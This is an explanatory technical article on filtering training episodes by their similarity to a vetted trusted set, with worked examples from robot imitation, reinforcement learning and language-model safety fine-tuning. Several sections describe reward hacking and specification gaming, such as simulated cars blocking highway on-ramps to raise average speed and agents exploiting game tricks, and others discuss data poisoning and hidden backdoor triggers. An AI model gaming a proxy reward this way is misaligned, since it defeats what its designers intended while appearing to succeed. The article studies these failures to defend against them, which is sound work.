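# Filtering training episodes by similarity to trusted behaviour

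## What the filter does and why it is used

Filtering training episodes by similarity to trusted behaviour cleans the data from which a machine learns to act. People vet a small set of good examples, and a program scores every other recorded example by how closely it resembles them. Low-scoring examples then get less weight in training or none. The idea comes from robotics. Researchers have since adapted it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to the text used to train language models.

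*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in a robot dataset. Six people remotely steered a simulated robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, giving 50 demonstrations each. The researchers labelled the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". A simple neural network that learned to copy all 300 demonstrations succeeded in 52.7% of its attempts. Trained on only the better pair's 100, it succeeded in 58.7%, but that gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence on its own. Adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's 100 had a clearer effect, lowering success to 46.7%.

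Now suppose that nobody had kept the operators' names, and an engineer had time to check only ten of the 300 recordings. The filter would pick the recordings most like those ten from the other 290, and the robot would copy them.

Whether a filter helps depends on the learner as well as on the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave the network a memory of recent observations, it scored 78.0% when trained on all 300 demonstrations and 66.0% when trained on only the better pair's. Discarding the other two thirds of the data would have lowered its score by 12 percentage points.

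### The terms

An episode is one recorded unit of behaviour used for training, such as one attempt at the nut, one run of a web-browsing agent, or one prompt with its response. The pool is the large unvetted collection of episodes (the 290), and the trusted set is the small vetted collection (the ten). A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives an action or text for each situation. The arm's policy takes the positions of the gripper and nut as input and outputs the next movement.

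Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the demonstrator's recorded action in each situation. Training commonly minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation. This formula does not depend on whether the action was a good one. As Bedi (2026) points out in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, a cloned policy therefore cannot distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones, and it imitates both.

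Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities, such as training a chatbot on a company's customer-service transcripts. When the data are prompts and approved responses, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. The objective in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) is the same negative log-probability as in behaviour cloning, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The same filtering idea can therefore be used for both robots and chatbots.

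Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a number called the reward. Designers can seldom write a reward that captures everything they want, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The real goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which goes together with short commutes in ordinary driving. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic already on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

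This is reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Laidlaw and colleagues define it precisely relative to a base policy, here a standard model of human driving. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

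### The procedure

The filter takes five steps.

1. Vet a trusted set. People check a small number of episodes and accept them as good.
2. Score the pool. A program gives each episode a similarity score, a number saying how close it is to the trusted set.
3. Set a threshold. Episodes above it stay, and episodes below it go or count for less. The share that stays is the retention rate.
4. Train on what remains, usually together with the trusted set.
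5. Test the trained policy itself, because a score that detects bad episodes well can still yield a bad policy, as Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found.

Du, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Retrieval*, carried out all five on another nut-and-peg task. Their trusted set held ten expert demonstrations of a simulated arm putting a square nut on the right-hand peg. Their pool held 400 machine-generated episodes, half of which ended with the nut on the wrong peg. They trained a network to compress each situation and action into a short list of numbers, and used the distance between lists to measure difference in behaviour. They scored each moment in the pool by how close it was to the nearest moment in the trusted set, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They kept the moments that scored above a threshold, set between 0.6 and 0.8, and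 cloned them together with the ten demonstrations.

The resulting policy succeeded in 75% of trials when given object positions and 58% when given camera images. A policy that cloned the whole pool, with the desired end state as an extra input, succeeded in 15% and 22% respectively.

Du and colleagues filtered single moments, whereas most methods in this field filter whole episodes. This let them keep the useful parts of episodes in which the arm carried the nut to the wrong peg. The approach and grasp scored well, since a grasp is the same whichever peg comes next, and scores fell only once the arm began to carry the nut the wrong way. A loose threshold let in some irrelevant data but did little harm, while a very strict one threw out useful data and performance dropped sharply.

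The filter can also compare episodes with a trusted policy, meaning one whose behaviour people accept as safe or a model trained only on the trusted set. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a base policy on 50 demonstrations from one proficient operator, and it placed the square nut in 38.7% of attempts. They then scored other operators' demonstrations by how far each action was from the one the base policy would have chosen. Adding all the demonstrations from the least compatible operator cut success to 27.3%. Adding only those that passed the filter gave 37.3%, so filtering prevented nearly all of the drop, but that operator's data still didn't improve the policy.

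Their score penalises an odd action only in situations familiar to the base policy. It accepts any action in unfamiliar situations, because training on them widens the range of situations the robot can handle. Someone filtering for safety might want the opposite rule.

### Three neighbouring methods

Other methods also steer training towards good behaviour, and they differ mostly in what somebody must know before starting.

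Reward filtering keeps the episodes with the highest reward. In a baseline experiment in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robot policy attempts each task 30 times, a success detector marks the attempts that worked, and fine-tuning uses only those. Methods such as STaR and ReST do something similar for language models. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes them as training on a model's own output after removing the episodes with negative reward. Reward filtering requires a reward for every episode, whether from a success detector, a learned reward model or an automatic answer checker, and if that reward is reliable, a trusted set is unnecessary.

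The trouble starts when the reward is only a proxy. Sorted by average speed, the runs in which cars blocked the on-ramps would come out on top, and the filter would select the hack. Even an honest success label can mislead. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head. The demonstration can succeed, and the robot that copies it may still drop the spoon. (One hybrid, quantilization, imitates only the demonstrations that rank highest on the proxy reward, which limits how far the policy can stray.)

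Judge filtering removes episodes that a person or a model flags as bad. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using another language model to score fine-tuning examples for helpfulness and safety, then dropping those with low scores. *OffSeeker* (2026) checks runs of a web-research agent for tool errors, format and correctness of the answer, then has a model judge their overall quality. About 33,000 runs passed. Judge filtering requires someone to specify in advance what counts as bad, and the judge must be able to recognise it. One advantage over a similarity score is that a judge can approve a good episode unlike anything in the trusted set, but it is weakest on faults that its instructions don't mention.

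A policy penalty leaves the data alone and acts during training. The policy still pursues the proxy reward, but it pays for departing from a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J(π, R̃) is the average proxy reward of the new policy π. The terms μ_π and μ_base record how often the new policy and the base policy visit each combination of situation and action. To compute χ², one takes the ratio μ_π/μ_base, subtracts 1 and averages over what the new policy does, so actions that the base policy almost never takes become very expensive. The weight λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

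In the traffic simulator, the human-like base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands; higher is better). Training on the proxy alone lowered the reward to −57.38. Training with the penalty gave −1.15, which is better than the base policy.

However, the method requires a trusted policy, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, a rough idea of how strong the correlation is, and an environment in which the new policy can act while it learns. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that the result depends heavily on the choice of proxy, and that the guarantee is weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with that correlation.

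Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the way one measures closeness to the base policy affects the result. They trained a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that favoured spending less on insulin. A controller that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations reached, or in situations and actions together, improved on the base policy, but penalising differences in actions alone did not. A similarity score based only on individual actions could miss the same problem.

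The similarity filter has fewer requirements than these methods. It needs a trusted set and a measure of similarity that places bad episodes far from good ones, which is the harder of the two to find. It doesn't need a reward, a list of faults, or a live environment before the final test.

### The appeal for alignment, and the price

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, but the reward function leaves out much of what designers intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes some well-known examples. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures bred for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. A designer could forbid each trick after seeing it, but this would not rule out tricks that nobody has thought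 of.

Comparing episodes with good examples can catch failures that the engineers never imagined. For example, a filter built on completed races can reject endless circling because it looks nothing like a completed race. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point about traffic, where human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. In the environments they studied, the hacking policies usually got their high proxy rewards in situations that the base policy was very unlikely to reach, so distance from trusted behaviour was a usable warning sign there.

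The argument holds only if the demonstrations convey whatever the designers leave out of the reward, a condition Carey states formally. If the trusted drivers never met a pedestrian, their recordings contain no information about how to treat one.

A drawback of the filter is that it also excludes good behaviour missing from the trusted examples. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) explains that if a pool consists entirely of good demonstrations that differ from the expert's, weighting them by closeness to the expert gives them all small weights and wastes them.

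### Where the method came from

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes how policies are derived from examples that pair states with actions. Such a policy depends on its teacher. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) sorts poor teaching into incorrect demonstrations, ambiguous demonstrations that add little to what the robot has already seen, and situations that nobody demonstrated. Filtering can remove incorrect demonstrations but can't supply missing ones, and a strict filter leaves more situations without a demonstration.

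As datasets grew, checking them by hand became too slow. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, faced the same mixture of good and bad data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents that learn from recorded StarCraft II games, trains an agent to imitate all the games, then fine-tunes it on those of top players. This generalised better than training on either collection alone. Other methods compared the pool with expert data directly. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) reviews several, including DWBC, which trains a classifier to pick expert-like behaviour out of a mixed pool. In 2023, André Correia and Luís Alexandre introduced an explicit safety version, DEFENDER, which filters reinforcement-learning episodes with the help of demonstrations. It forms part of the thesis *Improving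 the Robustness of Demonstration Learning*.

Similarity is now one of several criteria for selecting demonstrations in robotics. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group current methods by whether they assess a demonstration's quality, estimate its usefulness for a target task, or aim for variety across the selected set. Methods based on similarity to target data belong to the second group.

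Language-model researchers began filtering data for safety because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data look harmless. *GradShield* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example by its estimated effect on safety and removes the worst. *DataShield* (2026) derives regions of safe and unsafe meaning from several aligned models and measures where each example falls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses only unsafe behaviour as its reference and looks for examples that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as harmful outputs do. Unlike the robotics filter, it treats closeness to the reference as a reason to discard an example.

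## Choosing and vetting the trusted examples

A similarity score doesn't show whether the trusted examples are good, so people have to determine that beforehand. They need to know who produced the examples, who checked them and against what standard, and whether the examples cover the situations the policy will encounter.

### Who produced the examples

The robot recordings from the six operators show how much the producer matters. Mandlekar and colleagues cloned each skill tier separately, both on the nut task and on an easier one in which the arm moves a drink can from a large bin to a smaller one. The policies succeeded at these rates:

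| Operators | Can, simple network | Can, network with memory | Nut, simple network | Nut, network with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |

On the nut task, the simple network did more than twice as well with the experienced pair's demonstrations as with the inexperienced pair's. Using a network with memory nearly closed the gap on the can task but not on the nut task. The weaker operators also took longer to finish, and Mandlekar and colleagues list missed grasps among the mistakes that separate operators. Checking only whether the robot finished the task could let many such episodes through.

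These results date from 2021 and come from small networks that each learned a single task, but the problem persists. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) still treat demonstrators of unknown and uneven skill as normal in large datasets.

Skill is easy to confuse with style. Gandhi and colleagues describe two people putting a round nut on a peg. One moves across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moves down and then across. Both ways work, but if the trusted set holds only across-then-down episodes, down-then-across episodes will tend to score badly. In the square-nut experiment, they added demonstrations from four operators, one of whom had supplied the base set. Before any filtering, that person's extra demonstrations raised success by 15.6 percentage points, while those of the other three raised it by at most 1.6 points. Part of a compatibility score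 probably reflects just one person's habits.

A consistent trusted set can still be useful, because a policy that learns from a few conflicting demonstrations can fail badly partway through the task. Gandhi and colleagues therefore coached people while they recorded. They showed each newcomer five recordings from the base set, displayed a green or red signal during the demonstration, and rejected the demonstration if more than 5% of its steps conflicted with the base policy. Coached demonstrations raised success by up to 25%, while uncoached ones lowered it by 20%. The drawback is that the trusted set then contains only one way of doing the job.

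For a language model, the trusted episodes could be expert demonstrations, human-written answers, refusals or the output of an older model. A recording of an expert at work, such as a programmer fixing a bug, shows every step towards a good result, but only for the tasks that the expert took on. Written answers are easier to collect across many subjects. However, a reviewer who checks only whether an answer is correct and helpful won't find out whether training on it weakens the model's refusals.

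If a trusted set contained only refusals, a good answer to an ordinary question would bear little resemblance to it, because refusals show what to decline but not how to help with other requests. *DataShield* avoids this by pairing each harmful request with both a safe and an unsafe response, then scoring episodes by which kind they resemble more. Adding safe examples to the training data does not reliably replace filtering. In one comparison in *GradShield*, adding 100 safe examples cut the attack success rate from 75% to 8% when the bad data were only implicitly harmful, but only from 98% to 93% when the bad data were openly harmful questions and answers.

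Output from an older model may be unsafe to train on, even if it is cheap and people already know how that model behaves. Alpaca, for example, is a widely used and seemingly harmless collection of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. In one of *DataShield*'s tests, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium complied with 62.0% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on all of Alpaca. Compliance was 59.1% after removing random examples, and 17.2% after removing those with the highest risk scores.

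### Who checked them, and against what

Even a carefully collected set may contain a few bad examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much contamination in such a set can be tolerated by defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data of a model such as an image classifier. All five defences studied relied on a small set of clean images. With 100 clean images, one detector caught 99.95% of the poisoned images elsewhere. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%, far below the 50% expected from random deletion.

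A method for removing hidden triggers from a trained model was also fragile. Eight bad images among 1,000 raised the attacker's success rate from 12.58% to 81.82%. A method that learns how much weight to give each training image was more robust. With 20 wrong labels among its 100 reference images, accuracy fell from 91.18% to 81.84%, still above the 69.99% without a defence.

Most of these were deliberate attacks on images, and the damage depended heavily on the method, so the figures don't transfer directly to robots or chatbots. But the weakness applies to any score based on the nearest trusted example, such as the one Du and colleagues used for the nut and peg. One bad moment in the trusted set would give a high score to every moment in the pool that resembles it.

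Careful review catches some flaws in trusted examples better than others. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting images with wrong labels, though they still missed some. When an attacker had altered the pixels slightly and left the label correct, people did about as well as chance. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report that the 48 professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of such images.

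Reviewers therefore need a written standard that covers how an episode reaches its result as well as the result itself. A reviewer who checks only that the robot picked up the spoon will approve the demonstration in which it gripped the edge of the spoon's head.

### How a flaw passes through the filter

Suppose the assistant agrees with a user's mistaken claim in 10% of trusted episodes and 2% of the pool. Reviewers who like to be agreed with could easily approve such episodes.

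Exact reweighting towards the trusted set gives each episode e in the pool the weight

w(e) = q(e) / p(e)

where q(e) is how common the episode is under trusted behaviour and p(e) is how common it is in the pool. This is the density ratio, which programs have to estimate in practice. As long as the pool contains every kind of trusted behaviour, the flawed share after reweighting is

Σ_flawed p(e)w(e) / Σ_all p(e)w(e) = Σ_flawed q(e) / Σ_all q(e) = 10%.

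In a pool of 10,000 episodes, 2% are flawed, compared with 10% of the trusted set. The flawed episodes get an average weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and the sound ones get 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The 200 flawed episodes then count as 1,000 and the 9,800 sound ones as 9,000, so the filter has raised the flawed share of the pool from 2% to 10%.

Discarding episodes can be worse than reweighting them. If this fault were the only difference between trusted behaviour and the pool, the 200 flawed episodes would rank at the top. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of the pool would produce a training set in which 10% of episodes are flawed, and keeping only the top 5% would raise that share to 40%.

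If the fault instead occurred in 2% of trusted episodes and 10% of the pool, exact reweighting would cut it only to 2%, because a filter cannot remove a flaw that its reference shares. A cruder score that doesn't detect the fault would leave its rate roughly unchanged. That would be lucky in the first case, but the same score would also let the fault through if the trusted set were free of it.

The same thing happens when a learner is rewarded for resemblance. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out that a bonus for resembling a mix of good and poor demonstrations rewards imitating either kind equally. The learner may end up worse than one that had no demonstrations.

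A model trained on flawed examples doesn't always repeat the flaws at the same rate, though. *Transcendence* (2024) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned chess by predicting the next move in games by human players up to a certain skill level. The models could outplay those players because different players make different mistakes. Picking the most probable move in effect takes a majority vote among the players, which removes mistakes that few of them share.

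Voting helps with slips, but not with a misconception or preference that most of the demonstrators share. Suppose the 10% of flawed answers all come from one kind of question, which makes up an eighth of the trusted set and which people get wrong 80% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer will get every such question wrong, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The chess models were small and date from 2024, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on model size.

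### How many examples, and which ones

Very small trusted sets can work if the filter has other information to use. Han and colleagues used 22 images to clean a collection of 50,000 that contained 500 poisoned ones. They used two confirmed poisons and 20 clean images, two from each of the collection's ten classes. Their filter compares every remaining image with those 22 and removes it if the poisons outweigh the clean images in a vote weighted by similarity.

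Against three kinds of attack, the program found at least 480 of the 500 on average and discarded no more than 2% of the data, though 35% to 51% of what it discarded was clean. Four attacks that plant a hidden trigger were harder to stop and still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. The program had also learned which pictures resemble each other from a separate collection of labelled images, so it didn't have to learn that from the 22.

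Covering all the classes mattered more than the number of trusted images. When Han and colleagues drew the trusted images at random, the program threw out roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 when they drew evenly from the ten classes. For a robot, this suggests taking a couple of episodes from each starting position before adding more from the most common one.

The two confirmed poisons were also useful. A filter with only good examples for comparison has to treat any departure from them as suspect, and a few bad examples indicate which departures matter. Gandhi and colleagues likewise set their thresholds using a handful of demonstrations they already knew were incompatible.

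*GradShield* claims that a single safety example is enough for a reliable score. That example is a harmful request, and the score estimates how far training on an episode would push the model towards complying with it. To test the claim, the researchers scored 500 fine-tuning examples, 100 from each of five datasets, against each of ten harmful requests. The scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of the scores from the other nine.

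This shows that the ten requests give consistent results, but not that those results are correct. All ten came from the same benchmark. The 500 examples also mixed two benign datasets with three harmful ones, and such large differences make a high correlation easier to get than it would be within one company's fairly uniform data. The filter's performance is better evidence. Using one request, it cut the attack success rate from 98% to 1% when 100 openly harmful examples were hidden among 1,000 ordinary ones.

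This method depends heavily on the model that computes the score, which has already learned to refuse. To test what happens when that training is weakened, the researchers fine-tuned the scoring model on a mixture of benign and harmful data, used it to filter a fixed dataset, and trained a fresh model on what was left. As the scoring model became more harmful, so did the models trained on its selections. When they fine-tuned the scoring model only on benign data, the filter kept working. An engineer who relies on one trusted example therefore has to vet the scoring model as carefully as they would vet a larger trusted set.

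*DataShield* spreads that risk by taking its reference from three models made by different companies. The researchers then trained four other models on the filtered Alpaca data. On one set of harmful requests, these models complied 8.8% to 17.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% to 25.1% for the best rival method that used a single model's measure. The advantage ranged from 3.7 to 7.9 percentage points across the four models. Part of it may come from *DataShield*'s more detailed description of safe and unsafe behaviour within each model. Averaging over models should reduce errors specific to one of them, but it won't correct errors that all three share.

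Engineers need more trusted examples when they train a policy on the trusted set and compare the pool with that policy, because a policy that can't do the task is a poor reference for assessing other episodes. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a fifth of their data was enough for 75% to 100% success on the easier tasks, but performance on the harder ones suffered substantially even with half of it.

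### Going beyond the demonstrator

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that an imitator cannot improve on its expert without a reward or some other correction. Several methods try to overcome this limit.

The best known is T-REX, from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It starts from flawed demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each situation, and adding these up gives a total R for each demonstration. The model's probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

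exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the ranking. Reinforcement learning then optimises behaviour for the highest reward, which can produce better behaviour than any in the demonstrations. If demonstrations that go further rank higher, the learner can go further than all of them.

With 12 demonstrations per game from half-trained players, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221.3, against 32 for the best demonstration. Ranking demonstrations doesn't take much expertise. Online workers who watched the videos in pairs picked the better player only 63% to 88% of the time, but T-REX trained on their rankings still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

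*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which introduced D-REX, removes the human ranking. D-REX clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This is a sensible way to learn that steady behaviour is better than erratic behaviour. But if the demonstrator has a consistent bad habit, the runs with the least noise, which rank highest, also reproduce that habit most faithfully.

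These methods give up part of the protection that similarity provides, because the learner pursues a learned reward outside the region where anyone has checked it. In Q\*bert, for example, the best demonstration scored 800, and T-REX scored 32,345.8 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward wasn't a good predictor of the true score in that game. In Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, T-REX scored 0.

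A similarity filter would probably have rejected the Q\*bert trick, which would be a pity in a video game. But a filter ought to reject the unfamiliar trick in the traffic simulator, which was blocking the on-ramps. An engineer can't tell which kind of trick a new one is from the learned reward or from its distance from the demonstrations.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis let the learner switch between following the expert and relying on its own experience. It gained up to 130% more reward than a standard learner without an expert, and it could outperform a flawed expert. Unlike the filter, their method requires a reward that measures what the designers want.

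Pan and colleagues use a record of who made each demonstration to separate good behaviour from bad. They assume that everyone mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. A program learns to predict who produced each action, which separates the two kinds because some people produce more of one than others do. This doesn't show which kind is good, so an expert has to answer at least one query. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal data, even when just 5% to 15% of each person's actions were good. Its second stage uses reinforcement learning on the score learned in the first, and the researchers warn that maximising this score can favour a small subset of high-scoring actions over the full range of good behaviour.

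### Checks to run before filtering

The easiest check is to hold out some trusted episodes and score them as if they came from the pool. If they don't rank near the top, the filter will probably discard good episodes of the same kind. It helps to hold out all of one person's episodes at a time, and then all the episodes from one kind of situation. If a second expert's good episodes score badly against the first expert's, the score is measuring style.

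Someone other than the producer should then vet the set against the written standard, without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. Mixing in a few episodes with known faults shows how many a reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flawed episodes independently, 9% get past both. At the 86% miss rate for the subtly altered images, about 74% would. The real figures would probably be higher, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things. A second reviewer adds little for faults that subtle, and an engineer would do better to test how the episodes affect a trained model.

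When the reference is an older model, or everything that one operator recorded, reviewers can check only a sample. A random sample must contain 29 episodes to have a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs in 10% of episodes, and 149 if the fault occurs in 2%. Reviewers should also count the faults in a sample of the pool, because any fault that is more common in the trusted set than in the pool will probably become more common after filtering.

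Finally, someone should list the situations the policy will encounter and count the trusted episodes that cover each. Where the count is zero, a low score means only that the episode is unfamiliar. The engineers can record new demonstrations for that situation, send its episodes to a human reviewer instead of the filter, or avoid using the finished policy there.

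## Scoring robot and control episodes

Robotics researchers have four main ways to score each episode in the pool against a vetted trusted set. They compare each recorded action with what a trusted policy would have done, train a classifier to tell trusted episodes from pool episodes, measure the distance to the nearest trusted example, or estimate how training on the episode would change a model's predictions of trusted actions. These methods define closeness differently, so the same episode can rank high by one and low by another.

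### Likelihood under a trusted policy

The simplest score for an episode is the average of log π(a|s) over its steps, where π is a policy trained on the trusted set.

Gandhi and colleagues adapt this to policies that output one predicted action instead of a set of probabilities by taking the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. If recorded actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, a larger squared difference always means a lower likelihood, so both versions rank actions the same way.

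They also measure how familiar each situation is, by training five networks on the base demonstrations and checking how widely the five predictions spread. The compatibility of a state-action pair is then

M(s, a) = 1 − min((π_base(s) − a)² / λ, 1) if novelty(s) < η

M(s, a) = 1 otherwise.

Here novelty(s) is the standard deviation of the five predictions. The threshold λ is the squared error at which an action counts as completely incompatible, and η is the spread at which a situation counts as unfamiliar. For the square nut, the researchers set λ to 0.4 and η to 0.05. These three invented pairs show how the formula works with those settings:

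| Situation and action | Novelty | Squared error | Calculation | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper above the nut, moves down as usual | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 − 0.04/0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gripper above the nut, swings sideways | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1 − min(1.5, 1) | 0 |
| Nut has rolled to the table's edge, gripper swings sideways | 0.09 | 0.60 | unfamiliar, so it passes | 1 |

The two sideways swings are equally far from the prediction, but one gets the lowest possible score and the other the highest.

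On the square nut task, the base policy succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding the least compatible operator's demonstrations lowered success to 27.3%, and filtering them only brought it back to 37.3%. Extra demonstrations from the person who had recorded the base set raised success to 54.3% unfiltered and 61.0% filtered. With the other two operators' filtered data, success reached 42.0% and 42.7%.

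In Gandhi and colleagues' task of placing a hammer in a drawer, filtered data sometimes gave worse policies than the base policy, contrary to their statement that it gave policies at least as good. The base policy succeeded in 24.7% of attempts, while filtered data from the two least compatible operators gave 12.0% and 4.0%. The 4.0% result was the same without filtering. Filtering also did little for uncoached newcomers, whose demonstrations gave 20.8% before filtering and 22.0% after.

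Letting unfamiliar situations pass is a deliberate choice, and some theory supports it. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied a learner that clones the trusted set and the pool together without weighting. It found that wrong actions do harm in situations the expert also visits. If the pool never overlaps with those situations, the learner keeps the same kind of guarantee as one that clones only the trusted set, because a policy that follows the expert never reaches the situations where the pool's actions were bad.

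That proof treats the policy as a lookup table with a separate entry for each situation, but a neural network can carry bad behaviour over from one situation to another. A push or a dropped object may also put a real robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it will copy whatever behaviour the pool contained.

The automatic pass is therefore a serious safety gap. Suppose an engineer averages M over an episode of 100 steps. A sound episode that scores 0.9 at every step averages 0.9. An episode that scores 0.9 for ten steps, then enters unfamiliar states and does something dangerous for the remaining 90, averages 0.99 because each unfamiliar step scores 1. Changing the second line of the formula from 1 to 0 would lower the dangerous episode's average to 0.09, but would also penalise every demonstration of how to recover a nut that has rolled away. Either way, the result depends on how well the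 novelty measure works, and five networks trained on the same few demonstrations can all make the same bad prediction.

Predicting a single action can give good episodes large errors, even in familiar situations. If half the trusted demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts a path through the middle, far from both good routes. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure treats the base set's preferences as correct. If the first demonstrator pours the cereal before the milk, the system steers everyone else towards doing the same.

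### A classifier for trusted and pool episodes

A classifier can score episodes without a policy that can do the task. The engineer labels trusted episodes 1 and pool episodes 0, then trains a network to output a score d(e) between 0 and 1, drawing equal numbers of each during training.

Li and colleagues show how to turn that output into the density ratio q(e)/p(e), which compares how common an episode is under trusted behaviour and in the pool. (Li and colleagues score single state-action pairs and add the trusted set to the pool, but the algebra is the same.) For each e, training pushes d towards the value that maximises

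q(e) log d(e) + p(e) log(1 − d(e)).

Setting the derivative with respect to d(e) to zero gives q/d = p/(1 − d), so

d(e) = q(e) / (q(e) + p(e)) and d(e) / (1 − d(e)) = q(e) / p(e).

An episode that is five times as common under trusted behaviour as in the pool gets d = 5/6 and a ratio of 5. Computing the ratio from d avoids estimating q and p separately, which is very hard for recordings that consist of thousands of numbers.

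Weighted cloning multiplies each episode's usual cloning loss by this ratio. With exact ratios and unlimited data, the policy learns as if the expert had recorded the whole pool.

A good episode in the pool can get an output well below 1. Suppose half the pool is good, half is bad, and the two kinds never overlap. Good episodes are then twice as common under trusted behaviour as in the pool, so they get a ratio of 2 and an output of 2/3. A cutoff of 0.9 would discard all of them.

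Li and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is a lookup table, weighted cloning gives exactly the same policy as cloning the trusted set alone. A good action that appears only in the pool has a trusted count of zero, so it gets zero weight. The pool helps only if the classifier generalises, giving high outputs to actions that resemble trusted ones but aren't in the trusted set. In their experiments, a penalty that stops the output from changing sharply between similar inputs was crucial. Which actions count as similar therefore depends on the network and its input features, not on the density-ratio formula.

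Tests of this method used four simulated walking robots, each with one expert episode and two kinds of pool. One pool mixed expert episodes with copies in which noise had corrupted the actions. The other held all the data from a learning agent's training up to expert-level performance. On the noisy pool, unweighted cloning of all the data did worse than cloning the single expert episode, but on the other pool it did better. Weighted cloning did well on both, while two older methods, DemoDICE and DWBC, each did well on only one.

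Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC) trains the policy and the classifier together. Its classifier also receives the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. Li and colleagues object that the classifier's output then no longer has to match the density ratio, so the weights lose their theoretical meaning.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled episodes

Labelling the whole pool 0 is fine for estimating a ratio but less suited to a yes-or-no decision, because some of those episodes are good. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for this situation, where some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled.

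*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts from a trusted set only 0.1% to 0.4% the size of the pool. It creates bad examples by pairing a situation from one recording with an action from another or with random values. Several classifiers learn to separate these mismatched pairs from the trusted ones. Each classifier averages its outputs over an episode, and a majority vote decides whether the episode counts as trusted. The selected episodes become the positive examples for the next round, and the process repeats until fewer than about 2% of the selections change.

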